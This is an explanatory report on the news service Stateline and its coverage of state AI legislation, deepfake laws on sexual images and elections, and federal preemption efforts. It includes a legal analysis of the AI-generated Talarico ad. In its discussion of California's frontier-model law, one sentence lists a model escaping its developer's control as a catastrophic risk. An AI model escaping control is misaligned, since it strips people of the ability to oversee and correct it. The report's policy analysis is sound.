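# Stateline's reporting on state AI bills, deepfake laws and federal preemption

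## What Stateline is and how it reports

Stateline is a nonprofit news service that covers state policy across the United States. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large charity that funds policy research, launched it in 1998. Since 2023 it has been part of States Newsroom, a nonprofit network of news outlets in the state capitals. Its reporters look for issues that several states are facing at once, and artificial intelligence has become one of them. Stateline has written about state bills that regulate AI and about laws on deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that use AI to make a real person appear to do or say something they did not. It has also followed attempts in Washington to override such laws through preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter.

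Anyone following AI law in the United States has fifty state legislatures to watch, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the end of 2025 and the states were legislating anyway. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (2026) reports more than 1,000 state bills in 2025, of which roughly 100 became law in 38 states. For the 2026 sessions, Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, dislikes having many different state rules, so it has a reason to stress the number.

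Newspapers cut their statehouse reporters by 35 percent between 2003 and 2014. The total number of statehouse reporters has since recovered somewhat, from 1,592 in 2014 to 1,761 in 2022, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nonprofits Fill the Gap in Statehouse News Coverage*. Nonprofits and student journalists have taken up some of the work that newspapers dropped, and nonprofits' share of statehouse reporters grew from 6 percent to 20 percent over the same eight years. Coverage can still be thin. After North Dakota's governor gave his State of the State speech in January 2024, two reporters were waiting with questions, and both worked for the same States Newsroom outlet, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *This nonprofit has newsrooms in all 50 state capitals* (2024).

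Stateline exists to fill a gap that would remain even if each capital had more reporters. A reporter who spends the session covering one legislature has little time to find out what the other 49 are doing. Scott Greenberger, Stateline's executive editor and a former statehouse reporter in Texas and Massachusetts, made this case to the trade publication Nieman Lab in 2023. He argued that national groups push the same policy in many states at once, and that a reporter in a single statehouse "might not understand that some legislation is part of something bigger."

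Fitzgerald's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025) shows the method. President Trump had just signed an executive order against state AI laws (the December 2025 order). Madyson Fitzgerald, a Stateline reporter, called state lawmakers instead of focusing on the White House. She quoted a Republican from South Carolina and Democrats from South Dakota and Colorado, and reported on a letter to Congress signed by 280 state lawmakers. Her national figure, 38 states with AI measures that year, came from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan body that tracks bills. She also described what California, Florida, Illinois and half a dozen other states had done or were planning. A news outlet covering only South Carolina or South Dakota could have reported only a small part of this on its own.

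### From Pew to States Newsroom

The service went online as stateline.org, with a staff drawn largely from national journalism. Stateline's *Welcome to Our Website* (1999) introduced the founders. Ed Fouhy, a former network news executive, was in charge, and Gene Gibbons, previously senior White House correspondent for Reuters, was managing editor. From the start, the staff did original reporting on trends that cross state lines and compiled a daily roundup of what news organizations around the country were publishing about state government.

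Pew kept Stateline for a quarter of a century. In April 2012, Stateline (2012) announced a move to the website of the Pew Center on the States, where its stories would appear beside Pew's own policy research. The move was convenient for readers, but it also put a newsroom inside an institution whose main business was not journalism.

On March 8, 2023, Pew announced that it would hand Stateline to States Newsroom, along with a $3 million grant to ease the transition. Nieman Lab's *Pew’s Stateline finds a new home with nonprofit States Newsroom* (2023) reports Greenberger's explanation that Pew thought Stateline would do better in an organization "focused purely on news" than in one where journalism was only part of the mission. He also wanted wider reach, and said the merger gave Stateline a footprint that nobody else could come close to matching. Chris Fitzsimon, the director of States Newsroom,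 wanted Stateline's skill at comparing states. He said similar fights over higher education or election rules break out in many capitals, often with the same people behind them, and he hoped the combined newsrooms could work out who those people were and what they were after.

The move took effect in May 2023, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *U.S. State Policy Archived Project*. States Newsroom was growing quickly and had journalists in 32 states when Pew announced the move. CJR found that by April 2024 it was running 39 newsrooms of its own and had partner outlets in the other 11 states, with more than 220 full-time employees and an annual budget above $22 million.

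### The staff, and how a story travels

Stateline is small. In April 2024, its *About Us* listed sixteen people, including Greenberger, managing editor Barbara Barrett and a copy editor. Three of the writers covered health care, and others covered the environment, housing, criminal justice, demographics, or business and labor. Nobody had technology as a beat. Fitzgerald, the main byline on AI, was listed as "content producer" and staff writer, a Virginian who had worked at local papers around Richmond. The closest beat to election deepfakes was voting rights, which Matt Vasilogambros covered. Beats may well have changed since, but Greenberger was still executive editor in 2026, according to States Newsroom's *Scott S. Greenberger*.

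Stateline has so few staff that it depends on other publications to carry its work. It is free to read, runs no advertisements and encourages other outlets to republish its stories. The journalism professor Dan Kennedy notes in *Chris Fitzsimon tells us how States Newsroom has built a nationwide statehouse news network* (2025) that States Newsroom has the same policy across its network and publishes under a Creative Commons license, a standard way to let others reprint work without asking.

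Fitzgerald's December story shows how Stateline's reporting reaches other outlets. States Newsroom posted it on News From The States, the site that gathers stories from all its outlets, on December 12, the day after Trump signed the order. Route Fifty, a trade publication for state and local government workers, ran the full text and credited Stateline at the top and bottom. On December 16, a local site in Arkadelphia, Arkansas, printed it with Fitzgerald's byline and a closing line that mentioned the *Arkansas Advocate*, the States Newsroom outlet in that state.

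Reprints are not always exact copies. *States Will Keep Pushing AI Laws Despite Trump’s Efforts to Stop Them*, as reprinted in the Denver weekly Westword, has an extra paragraph near the top with the order's complaints about Colorado's AI law. Westword's editors also changed "said" to "says" in many places and cut "to Stateline" from Fitzgerald's mention of a technology lobbyist's statement. These changes don't distort the story, but the Colorado paragraph is not Stateline's reporting, so the safest text to quote is the one on Stateline's own site, News From The States or Route Fifty.

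### Stateline's work and its sister newsrooms' work

A more serious mistake is confusing Stateline's stories with those of States Newsroom national reporters who do not work for Stateline. Local editors receive both under the same terms, often on the same day and on the same subject.

One article about the December 2025 order ran under at least three labels. News From The States published it at 7:56 p.m. on the day of the signing as States Newsroom's *Trump signs order intended to block states from regulating AI* (2025), a report from the Oval Office ceremony by Jacob Fischler. Fischler is deputy chief of States Newsroom's Washington bureau, which covers Congress, the White House and the Supreme Court, focusing on how their decisions affect the states. The *Missoula Current*, a Montana news site, reprinted the article as *Trump signs order to block states from regulating AI* and wrongly put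 "(Stateline)" before the first sentence. The *Pagosa Daily Post*, a Colorado site, credited it to *Colorado Newsline*, another outlet in the network, whose version had a paragraph about Colorado in the middle.

The two December stories overlap in part but otherwise differ. Fitzgerald's piece contains the same Trump quotation about "one source of approval or disapproval" that Fischler had reported the night before, and the version on News From The States links to his report. Fischler quotes Trump, two White House officials and an environmental group, but no state lawmakers. The figure of 1,000 pending state AI bills comes from a remark by the White House adviser David Sacks in Fischler's article. Anyone working from the Montana copy would attribute that number to Stateline, but Stateline's own story used the NCSL count of states.

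Readers can't identify a Stateline article just by whether it compares states or reports from Washington. Paige Gross reports on the technology industry for States Newsroom from Philadelphia, and her beat includes how individual states regulate new technology, according to Tri-Cities Business News. Stateline might run a piece like her comparison of California's and Colorado's approaches to AI legislation, but Route Fifty correctly credits that article to "Paige Gross, States Newsroom." Jonathan Shorman, who covers democracy for States Newsroom and writes about fights between state and federal power, could also be mistaken for a Stateline reporter. The most reliable sign is the last line of the article, which in a Stateline story normally identifies the author as a "Stateline reporter" and gives an address at stateline.org. That line usually remains even when the byline is missing.

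### Money and the dispute over independence

Stateline says it is funded by individual contributions and institutional grants. It refuses corporate donations, underwriting (sponsorship in return for a credit), and money from foreign governments or anonymous sources. Since 2023, however, its independence has depended on that of its parent, States Newsroom. People were arguing about States Newsroom's funding well before Stateline joined it.

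The argument goes back to how the network began. From late 2017 to October 2019 it was a project inside the Hopewell Fund, a Washington charity that houses and administers new ventures. Hopewell has given money to progressive advocacy groups and does not have to name its donors. In January 2020 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an exchange with the network in *States Newsroom Network* (2020). States Newsroom wrote that it had "decided to not disclose" its donors, as many other charities do, and called NewsGuard's method flawed. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, granted that the reporters were well-credentialed and well-meaning, but said their journalism "has been bought by people with a political agenda" and that journalists who expect others to be open should be open themselves.

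Within months States Newsroom changed its position. Inside Philanthropy's *Fill the Gaps* (2020) reported that by August 2020 it was listing every donor who had given more than $500 since it became a separate nonprofit in 2019. (CJR later gave the threshold as $1,000.) This met the main demand but did not cover the Hopewell years, and Fitzsimon did not tell the magazine who had paid for those. He replied that Hopewell had only done administrative work and "was never a 'donor'," that the project had raised its own funds, and that the money it carried over amounted to several weeks of operating expenses. NewsGuard was not satisfied and still classed the network as partisan in June 2024.

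Google is the most relevant donor on the 2020 list for AI coverage because it is among the companies that state AI laws would regulate. The same article reports that States Newsroom accepts no corporate donations, but it doesn't explain how that fits with Google's contribution or give the contribution's size. Google donated about three years before Stateline joined the network, whose ethics policy bars funders from any say in coverage, and there is no sign that the gift influenced a story. Still, a flat statement that the network takes no corporate money needs at least a footnote for 2020.

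The charge of a left-wing lean is partly right. CJR found that many of the larger donors lean left, although the list also includes the Indiana Chamber of Commerce Foundation. Reporters told the magazine that the national office wanted progressive-leaning commentary on the opinion pages. Fitzsimon didn't deny it. He called the editorial voice "center-left," compared it to that of older newspapers, and said that the opinion section was completely separate from the news and that donors had no part in shaping it. The four reporters CJR interviewed described almost no interference from above in their coverage. Four is a small number, and people seldom criticize their employer on the record, but nobody in the dispute has identified a news story that a donor changed.

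InfluenceWatch makes the harshest version of the case. It is a website of the conservative Capital Research Center and should be read as a partisan critic. Its profile calls the state outlets "left-of-center" and dwells on the Hopewell connection. Its best evidence is an old job advertisement in which States Newsroom described itself as a "progressive political journalism startup." But the profile doesn't apply the "left-of-center" label to Stateline. It gives only a neutral list of Stateline's subjects, such as ballot measures, road safety and rural health care, and a quotation from Greenberger.

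None of these critics discusses Stateline's AI stories. The 2020 exchanges came too early, CJR was writing about the outlets in the states, and InfluenceWatch has nothing on AI. Readers therefore have to judge the stories themselves, and Fitzgerald's December article is a fair place to begin. She quoted four people against the order and three for it, including Trump. The first opponent she quoted was a Republican, and Fitzgerald noted that Colorado's Democratic governor had backed a proposal in Congress to halt state AI laws. It is hard to find a partisan slant in the article. If it leans at all, it leans toward state legislators, who had their own powers to defend, and none of the legislators she quoted welcomed the order.

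## What counts as a state AI law, and what states have passed

In the totals that Stateline and others publish, each state AI law counts once, whether it imposes duties on every company that uses software to screen job applicants or only sets up a committee to write a report.

The broadest laws regulate automated decisions across many industries. The best-known example is Colorado's 2024 act, which covers "high-risk" systems that help make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and housing. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the act imposes duties of transparency, monitoring and discrimination prevention on both the developers of these systems and the companies that use them.

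Frontier model laws apply to far fewer companies because they cover only the developers of the most capable, large-scale AI models. California's 2025 law requires these developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report critical safety incidents to regulators, as Brennen explains in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Brennen directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University.

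Many other laws deal with a single use of AI. New York's law on companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user, requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. It also requires the chatbot to detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis line, according to Stateline's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026). Utah legislators barred health insurers from using AI to deny care without a doctor's input. California and Utah require police to disclose when they have used generative AI to help write a report, according to Watford, in *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, as Robbie Sequeira reported in *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026).

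Many early state AI laws created study commissions, and such laws require little or nothing of private companies. Texas, for example, set up an advisory council in 2023 and told state agencies to report which automated decision systems they used. Gross's *States strike out on their own on AI, privacy regulation* (2024), a States Newsroom article, cites late-2023 research on the 29 state AI laws then in existence, many of which mainly brought interested groups together to discuss the technology.

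### Stateline's survey of March 2025

Fitzgerald covered many of these subjects in Stateline's *As the Trump administration loosens AI rules, states look to regulate*, published in March 2025. In his first week back in office, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had directed more than 50 federal entities to carry out guidance on AI safety and security. The order had also required some agencies, including the Justice Department, to study how biased AI could affect civil rights. Serena Oduro, an analyst at the research institute Data & Society, told Fitzgerald that states would now have to "step up" to protect their residents.

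This overstates how much the states were reacting to Trump. Fitzgerald's own figures show that 31 states adopted resolutions or enacted legislation on AI in 2024, while the Biden order was still in force.

Fitzgerald followed Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, more closely than any other legislator. Bauer-Kahan was working on six AI bills, and Fitzgerald described three of them. One would make developers of generative AI publish records of their training material, another targeted services that make deepfake pornography, and a third would regulate automated decision systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the deepfake bill that October, but the bill on automated decisions did not pass that year.

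Bauer-Kahan had already won passage of a 2024 law that defined artificial intelligence in California's code. The law appears to be AB 2885, which the law firm Taft quotes as covering a "machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy." The definition is uniform within California, but other states can write their own.

Paul Lekas, who handles public policy for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained mainly about that freedom. He told Fitzgerald that states were defining AI differently and assigning different duties to developers, distributors and consumers. A company could therefore be a regulated developer in one state and have no obligations in the next. Lekas, who in March 2025 was talking largely about bills, said the industry was struggling to work out how to comply with all these laws "were they to pass."

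There is now more evidence for his objection. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, found that six states had taken four different approaches to therapy chatbots, so a product legal in one state could expose its maker to criminal charges in another. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, made the same complaint about definitions and duties in December 2026, as Jones reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026). Both associations represent companies that would have to comply, and neither Lekas's remarks nor the CCIA announcement includes an estimate of the cost.

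The March story also described a bill that would fund AI use rather than restrict it. Michael Keaton, a Republican in the Washington House, had sponsored the bill, which would give grants to small businesses that use AI for work such as wildfire tracking or cybersecurity. Applicants would have to commit to ethical uses and analyze the risks of their products. The House had passed the bill, and it was in a Senate committee when Fitzgerald wrote the story.

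The story's most important example was a broad bill against AI discrimination that Virginia's legislature had passed. Fitzgerald called Virginia the second state to pass one, but noted that Governor Glenn Youngkin still had to sign it. Youngkin vetoed it later that month.

### Colorado's law and California's

Virginia's bill would have joined Colorado's law, SB 24-205. The March story wrongly said that law had made Colorado the first state to "implement" sweeping AI regulations. Governor Jared Polis had signed it in May 2024, but its requirements were not due to take effect until February 2026. Fitzgerald's December 2025 story more accurately reported that talks had stalled in a special session that summer and that the law would now start in June 2026.

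The December story also said that "developers of AI systems" would have to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, in which a system treats people differently because of traits such as race, sex or disability. The story omitted deployers, the businesses that use a high-risk system. The statute placed a duty of reasonable care on both groups, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation* (2025), so a bank that bought a lending tool from a software company would have had duties of its own.

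Supporters and critics disagreed about whether a state should act before anyone has been harmed. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs an AI company in Denver, asked Gross whether Colorado was moving from "actual discrimination to the risk of discrimination before it happens." Krista Griffith, a Delaware legislator who sponsors AI bills, argued for such rules in speaking to Gross. Griffith asked how she could appeal if an algorithm wrongly denied her a mortgage. A law that applies only after discrimination is proven doesn't help much with that, because the applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

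Colorado never enforced the 2024 duties as first written. Legislators significantly scaled back the law in 2026, according to Brennen, and Fortune (2026) reported that they did so amid pressure from Polis, who had signed the original. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination that year. A reader of the December story alone would still think of Colorado as the state with the comprehensive law.

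California's frontier model law, SB 53, has fared better. Stateline reported that the law aims to prevent catastrophic harm "involving dozens of casualties or billion-dollar damages." The statute more precisely defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

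The law's threshold describes the risks that developers must plan for in advance. Stateline's paraphrase of it is fair but could give the impression that the law applies only after a disaster. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks. The December story mentions none of these duties.

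New York also passed a frontier law in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a bill that adds yearly audits by outside firms. By October 2026, three states had such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Connecticut adopted only one part of them, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

### Why the totals differ

Fitzgerald's December Stateline story gave NCSL's count of 38 states that had "adopted or enacted" AI measures "this year." Four days later, LexisNexis' *Will Trump’s Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025) put the number at 40, also from an NCSL analysis. The numbers probably differ because the counts were made at different times. Rumage's *Trump Wants to Stop AI Regulation. These States Have Other Ideas* ties the 38-state figure to the first half of 2025, so Stateline's figure seems to have been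 a midyear count.

Counts of state AI laws depend on when they were made and what period they cover. Brennen counted 121 AI laws in 39 states by July 1, 2025, and 159 in 46 states by the end of December. Gross's July 2024 figure of 28 states included every state that had ever passed an AI law, while Stateline's figure of 31 included only states that acted in 2024. A reader comparing those two figures might mistakenly conclude that only three more states had acted.

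"Adopted" refers to resolutions, which often express a legislature's opinion or call for a study. The March story explained this, but the December one said only "measures," which many readers will take to mean laws.

Groups that count AI laws also disagree about which ones qualify. The government relations firm MultiState found 136 enacted bills by late November in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, found 73 laws in 27 states for the same year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covered only bills that affect private companies and found 20 that had passed or were about to become law. DU CAID, a bill-tracking project, separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" bills, which mention AI within a law on another subject, such as health care or criminal justice. Gross's list goes further and includes general data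 privacy laws.

The biggest gap is between bills introduced and bills enacted. MultiState counted 1,136 bills, of which 136, or about one in eight, became law. The number of bills introduced is therefore a poor measure of what a company must do.

Engine's 2026 figure of more than 1,500 is the number of bills introduced. Brennen found 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1. That was only slightly fewer laws than a year earlier, but ten fewer states had passed any. Ten of the states without one were still in session, including California. According to Jones, California has since enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, so the total is now higher than 109.

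### Stateline's 2026 stories on particular uses

Several Stateline reporters cover AI. In 2026, Shalina Chatlani wrote about therapy chatbots, Sequeira about schools and Amanda Watford about policing, while Kevin Hardy and Fitzgerald each covered data centers.

In January, Chatlani reported on parents who had told a Senate committee about children who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and she interviewed a psychologist about why children trust software that agrees with everything they say. She also cited a review by John Shumate, a psychiatrist, and colleagues of 143 state bills touching on AI and mental health from January 2022 to May 2025. Only 20 laws that dealt with the subject directly and explicitly had passed, in 11 states.

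Her summary of the laws is less reliable. Chatlani wrote that Illinois and Nevada had "completely banned" AI for behavioral health. The Illinois law forbids companies to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional, but it still lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and recordkeeping, the Oregon television station KTVZ reported. Her opening sentence names ChatGPT as a target of the new laws, but many of them don't cover general-purpose chatbots not marketed as therapy, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). This omission is serious because one of the deaths in her story followed months of conversations with ChatGPT.

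She also left out California's 2025 law on companion chatbots. That law and New York's became the basis for most of the 14 chatbot laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026. Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in eight of those states, and Democrats controlled both in six. Brennen found that the parties differed mainly over parents' role, with Republican-backed bills more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

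Sequeira's June 10 story on schools gives more detail on what each law requires. Idaho requires districts to write their own policies and prohibits AI from replacing a human teacher. Oklahoma requires teachers to review anything AI produces before they use it in class, and lets parents opt their children out. Sequeira also covered bills that failed, such as a Florida proposal to keep most AI teaching tools from children before sixth grade, which passed the Senate 37-1 but died in the House. Justin Reich of MIT warned in the story that nobody yet has good evidence about what works, and compared the task to writing "a guide for aviation in 1905."

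Counts of AI education bills, like the national totals, depend on which bills are included. In that story, Sequeira used MultiState's count of more than 134 education bills in 31 states. FutureEd (2026) counted 71 in 27 states because it looked only at classroom instruction, and ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills that could affect students' use of AI.

Watford's policing story ran on June 26. A Colorado news site reprinted it under Stateline's name without a byline, but a copy posted by Mark43, a police software company quoted in the story, names Watford. She reported that systems could soon combine camera footage and police records to suggest suspects, and the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson objected that investigators would then start with an answer and work backwards. The story covers such risks well but gives little attention to law, with one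 sentence on the California and Utah rules and no quotes from legislators. Its examples of misuse mostly involve officers who used license plate readers to track people they knew, which a disclosure rule for police reports would not address.

Data center laws are a borderline case, and Brennen counts them separately. Fitzgerald reported in *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states* (2026) that Virginia had given up $1.6 billion in sales and use taxes in a year, and that lawmakers in Michigan, Maryland, Arizona and Georgia wanted to repeal or halt similar breaks. Earlier that month, Hardy covered data centers' effect on household electricity bills in *With electricity bills rising, some states consider new data center laws* (2026). By July, Washington and Maine, which Fitzgerald's story had not mentioned, had trimmed their tax breaks.

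Across these stories, Stateline gives little space to frontier models, study commissions or AI at work. Fortune, for example, reported that Connecticut now requires employers to tell workers and job applicants when they are dealing with AI. The limited coverage of frontier models is the most surprising. Chatlani interviewed Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored New York's frontier-model law, but her story identifies him only as the sponsor of "a law regulating AI transparency" and quotes him on lobbying.

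## Deepfake laws: sexual images and election material

States have passed two main kinds of deepfake law. Laws on sexual images protect anyone whose likeness appears in pornography without their consent. Such an image humiliates the victim even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a warning label would not help. Election laws protect candidates and voters from a harm that depends largely on voters believing a candidate said something that the candidate never said.

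Election deepfake laws are also harder to defend in court because the First Amendment gives political speech especially strong protection. They require a court to decide which depictions of a candidate are too deceptive to publish, whereas a law on sexual images can depend on whether the person depicted consented. Federal courts have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii.

### Sexual images made without consent

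Fitzgerald's Stateline article *States race to restrict deepfake porn as it becomes easier to create* (April 2024) begins with Uldouz Wallace, an actress who learned after a 2014 leak of hundreds of celebrities' intimate photos that hers were among them. Wallace spent years paying companies to take the photos down, and later found out that people had also used them to make fake pornography. She went public in 2022 and now heads Foundation Ra, a nonprofit that supports victims of such images.

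Fitzgerald's other main case was at Westfield High School in New Jersey, where sophomores allegedly made and spread deepfake pornography of Francesca Mani and other classmates in 2023. The principal notified the school community and offered counseling, and the school opened an investigation. Mani and her mother have since campaigned for legislation. Marc Berkman, who runs the Organization for Social Media Safety, told Fitzgerald that making a deepfake video no longer takes special equipment. Fitzgerald also cited similar reports from schools in California, Florida and Washington state.

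Indiana, Texas and Virginia allowed up to a year in jail plus fines for sharing deepfake pornography, while Hawaii allowed up to five years in prison. In 2019, Virginia amended its 2014 "revenge porn" law, which dealt with real sexual images posted without consent, to include artificial ones. Georgia and Hawaii updated their privacy laws to cover deepfakes. Florida, South Dakota and Washington widened their definitions of child pornography, and Washington made it a crime to possess a "fabricated depiction of an identifiable minor" in a sexual act.

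No federal law banned deepfake pornography at the time, and the two bills Fitzgerald named were stuck in committee. Dan McConchie, a Republican state senator in Illinois, told her that states could not wait for "an overtaxed federal judiciary."

Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or made with AI. MultiState notes that the act also requires online platforms to remove such images. The criminal ban took effect in May 2025 and the platforms' duty a year later, though Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* says the act took effect in May 2026. Advocates told Axios that platforms were removing posts inconsistently and that they expected strong enforcement to require lawsuits.

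The number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 between January and July 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026) reports that 48 states had such laws by July 2026, and that 36 of them covered both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults.

Lawmakers now disagree more about how to treat the companies involved than about whether to punish the person who makes or shares an image. In 2024 Jake Morabito of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, urged states to pursue "the bad actors" and leave software makers alone. Many legislators have not followed that advice. California's 2025 law, sponsored by Bauer-Kahan, targets services that make deepfake pornography, and MultiState expected bills in 2026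 to target AI platforms, payment processors and hosting services.

Fitzgerald's story is still a good guide to how states built these laws, but its list of penalties and its statement about federal law are out of date. It is also easy to credit to the wrong newsroom, because East Idaho News ran the full text under the name of the *Idaho Capital Sun*, another States Newsroom outlet, and only the phrase "told Stateline" shows that it came from Stateline.

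### Election material: labels and bans

Hoptown Chronicle's *States rush to combat AI threat to elections* is a reprint of an April 2024 article by Zachary Roth, the national democracy reporter for States Newsroom. It reached the Kentucky site through the *Kentucky Lantern* and is not Stateline's work.

Roth reported that state legislators had introduced 101 bills on AI and election disinformation since the start of 2023, according to the Voting Rights Lab, an advocacy group. Many people began taking the threat more seriously after thousands of voters received a robocall shortly before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. In the call, an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote.

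Roth's article is most useful for its account of loopholes. Wisconsin's new law required a label only on material from campaigns, so an outside group could publish an unlabeled deepfake. The law also covered only generative AI, although a video doctored with ordinary editing software can fool people just as well. Two Arizona bills applied only to impersonations of candidates, so they would have allowed a fake news anchor.

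That last gap looked more serious by 2026. Los Angeles County's registrar said that during California's June primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence like this.

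Of the 31 states with election deepfake laws, 28 require disclosure, which means they allow AI-made political material if it is labeled as such. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, cites these NCSL figures in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even with a label.

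South Dakota enacted its law, SB 164, in March 2025, according to the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supports such laws. The law is not one of the three bans NCSL lists, so a South Dakota campaign can keep circulating a properly labeled deepfake of an opponent.

Many laws of both kinds apply only for a set period before a vote. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that 90 days is the most common period. Texas's ban covers only the last 30 days, and Maryland's applies all year. Under a disclosure law with such a period, a campaign can publish an unlabeled deepfake before the period begins.

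Larkin (2025) compared 18 state laws in *Regulating Election Deepfakes* and found that they also differ on what counts as a label. Delaware prescribes an exact sentence. Hawaii required the label to tell viewers that the speech or conduct shown did not occur, which is much more informative than a note that AI was involved. Colorado requires the label's type to be at least as large as any other text on the screen.

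Penalties vary just as widely. Utah courts can impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. In Minnesota, a first offense can bring 90 days in jail, and a second within five years can bring five years in prison, according to the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024).

### A hard case: the Talarico ad

On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) published an ad about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. In it, a lifelike AI version of Talarico speaks to the camera for more than a minute and appears to read his social media posts. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, confirms that the footage is AI-generated, though the posts are real.

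The NRSC defended the deepfake by saying that voters were hearing "James Talarico's own words." That is mostly true, but Dale points out in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that the fake Talarico also praises the old posts, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching." There is no evidence that the real Talarico ever made these remarks, and the committee's source had no comment on them.

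A narrator calls the ad a "dramatic reading" at the start and end. The words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen for almost the whole ad, but they are small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Dale he missed them on first viewing. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the label "all but invisible" in the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*.

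Texas has no disclosure law, but if the NRSC had made the same ad about a candidate in Colorado, it would probably count as a deepfake under that state's law. Larkin quotes Colorado's definition: AI content that falsely appears authentic and shows a person "appearing to say or do something the individual did not say or do." Talarico wrote the posts but never gave the reading shown in the ad. Even if a court accepted that reading a man's own posts in his voice was fair, the invented remarks would still meet the definition. The ad also looks authentic, and Farid thought most people would not immediately know it was fake.

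The case would then depend on the label, which would probably not meet Colorado's requirements. In an ad with no other text, the label must be "easily readable by the average viewer," and one that a forensics expert overlooks is not. If the ad has other text, the label must be at least as large as that text. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to include information about the AI tool and the time of creation. The NRSC would have a much better argument in a state that required only some notice that AI was used.

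But Colorado's rule applies only in the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election. The ad came out 237 days before the November vote, so the rule would not have required a label.

A label is not in itself a defense under Texas's ban. The law covers a video that appears to show a real person performing an action that did not occur, and the ad fits that description. The person responsible must also have intended to injure a candidate or influence the election result, which is hard to deny about an attack ad.

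A jury could reasonably decide either way on intent to deceive. The label and the words "dramatic reading" would help the defense, while the faint type and the invented remarks would help a prosecutor. But the ban covers only material published or distributed within 30 days of an election, so the March release was legal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says the law also applies only to state races. Dale and Tuquero mention only the 30-day limit, but if Common Dreams is right, the NRSC could have released the ad just before the Senate election without breaking this law.

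An ad like this would carry more legal risk under Minnesota's ban. In Larkin's account, the ban applies only if a deepfake shows speech or conduct that never took place, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it. The deepfake must also depend on technical means, which excludes a human impersonator. The person who spreads it must act without the subject's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election.

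The ad appears to meet all of these conditions, and Larkin's list does not include the intent-to-deceive requirement that makes the Texas case doubtful. The NRSC's best argument would be that Talarico did engage in the speech because he wrote it, but that would not cover the invented remarks. The ban applies "with or without disclosure," according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, so even a large label would not exempt the ad.

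The March release would still fall outside Minnesota's restricted period, which Larkin gives as the 90 days before an election, but sharing the ad again in September would fall within it.

### The free speech objection

Opponents argue that such laws let the government punish political speech for its content. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued California on September 17, 2024, the day Governor Newsom signed AB 2839. The law prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days after it. Kohls also objected that the label requirement forced him to add words to his own speech.

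California replied that it had a strong interest in fair elections and had limited the law to serve that interest. Goldberg (2025) reports in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* that the state argued the law aimed to prevent voter confusion, set a high standard of proof, and applied only around elections. These arguments matter because a restriction on speech must be "narrowly tailored," meaning that it goes no further than a specific, important purpose requires.

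Goldberg finds the argument about timing weak. With primaries and special elections included, a window of 120 days before and 60 days after each election covers nearly the whole year. He suggests limiting the window to 60 days before the vote. That would address one complaint about AB 2839, but not Kohls's broader objection to the state judging political content at all.

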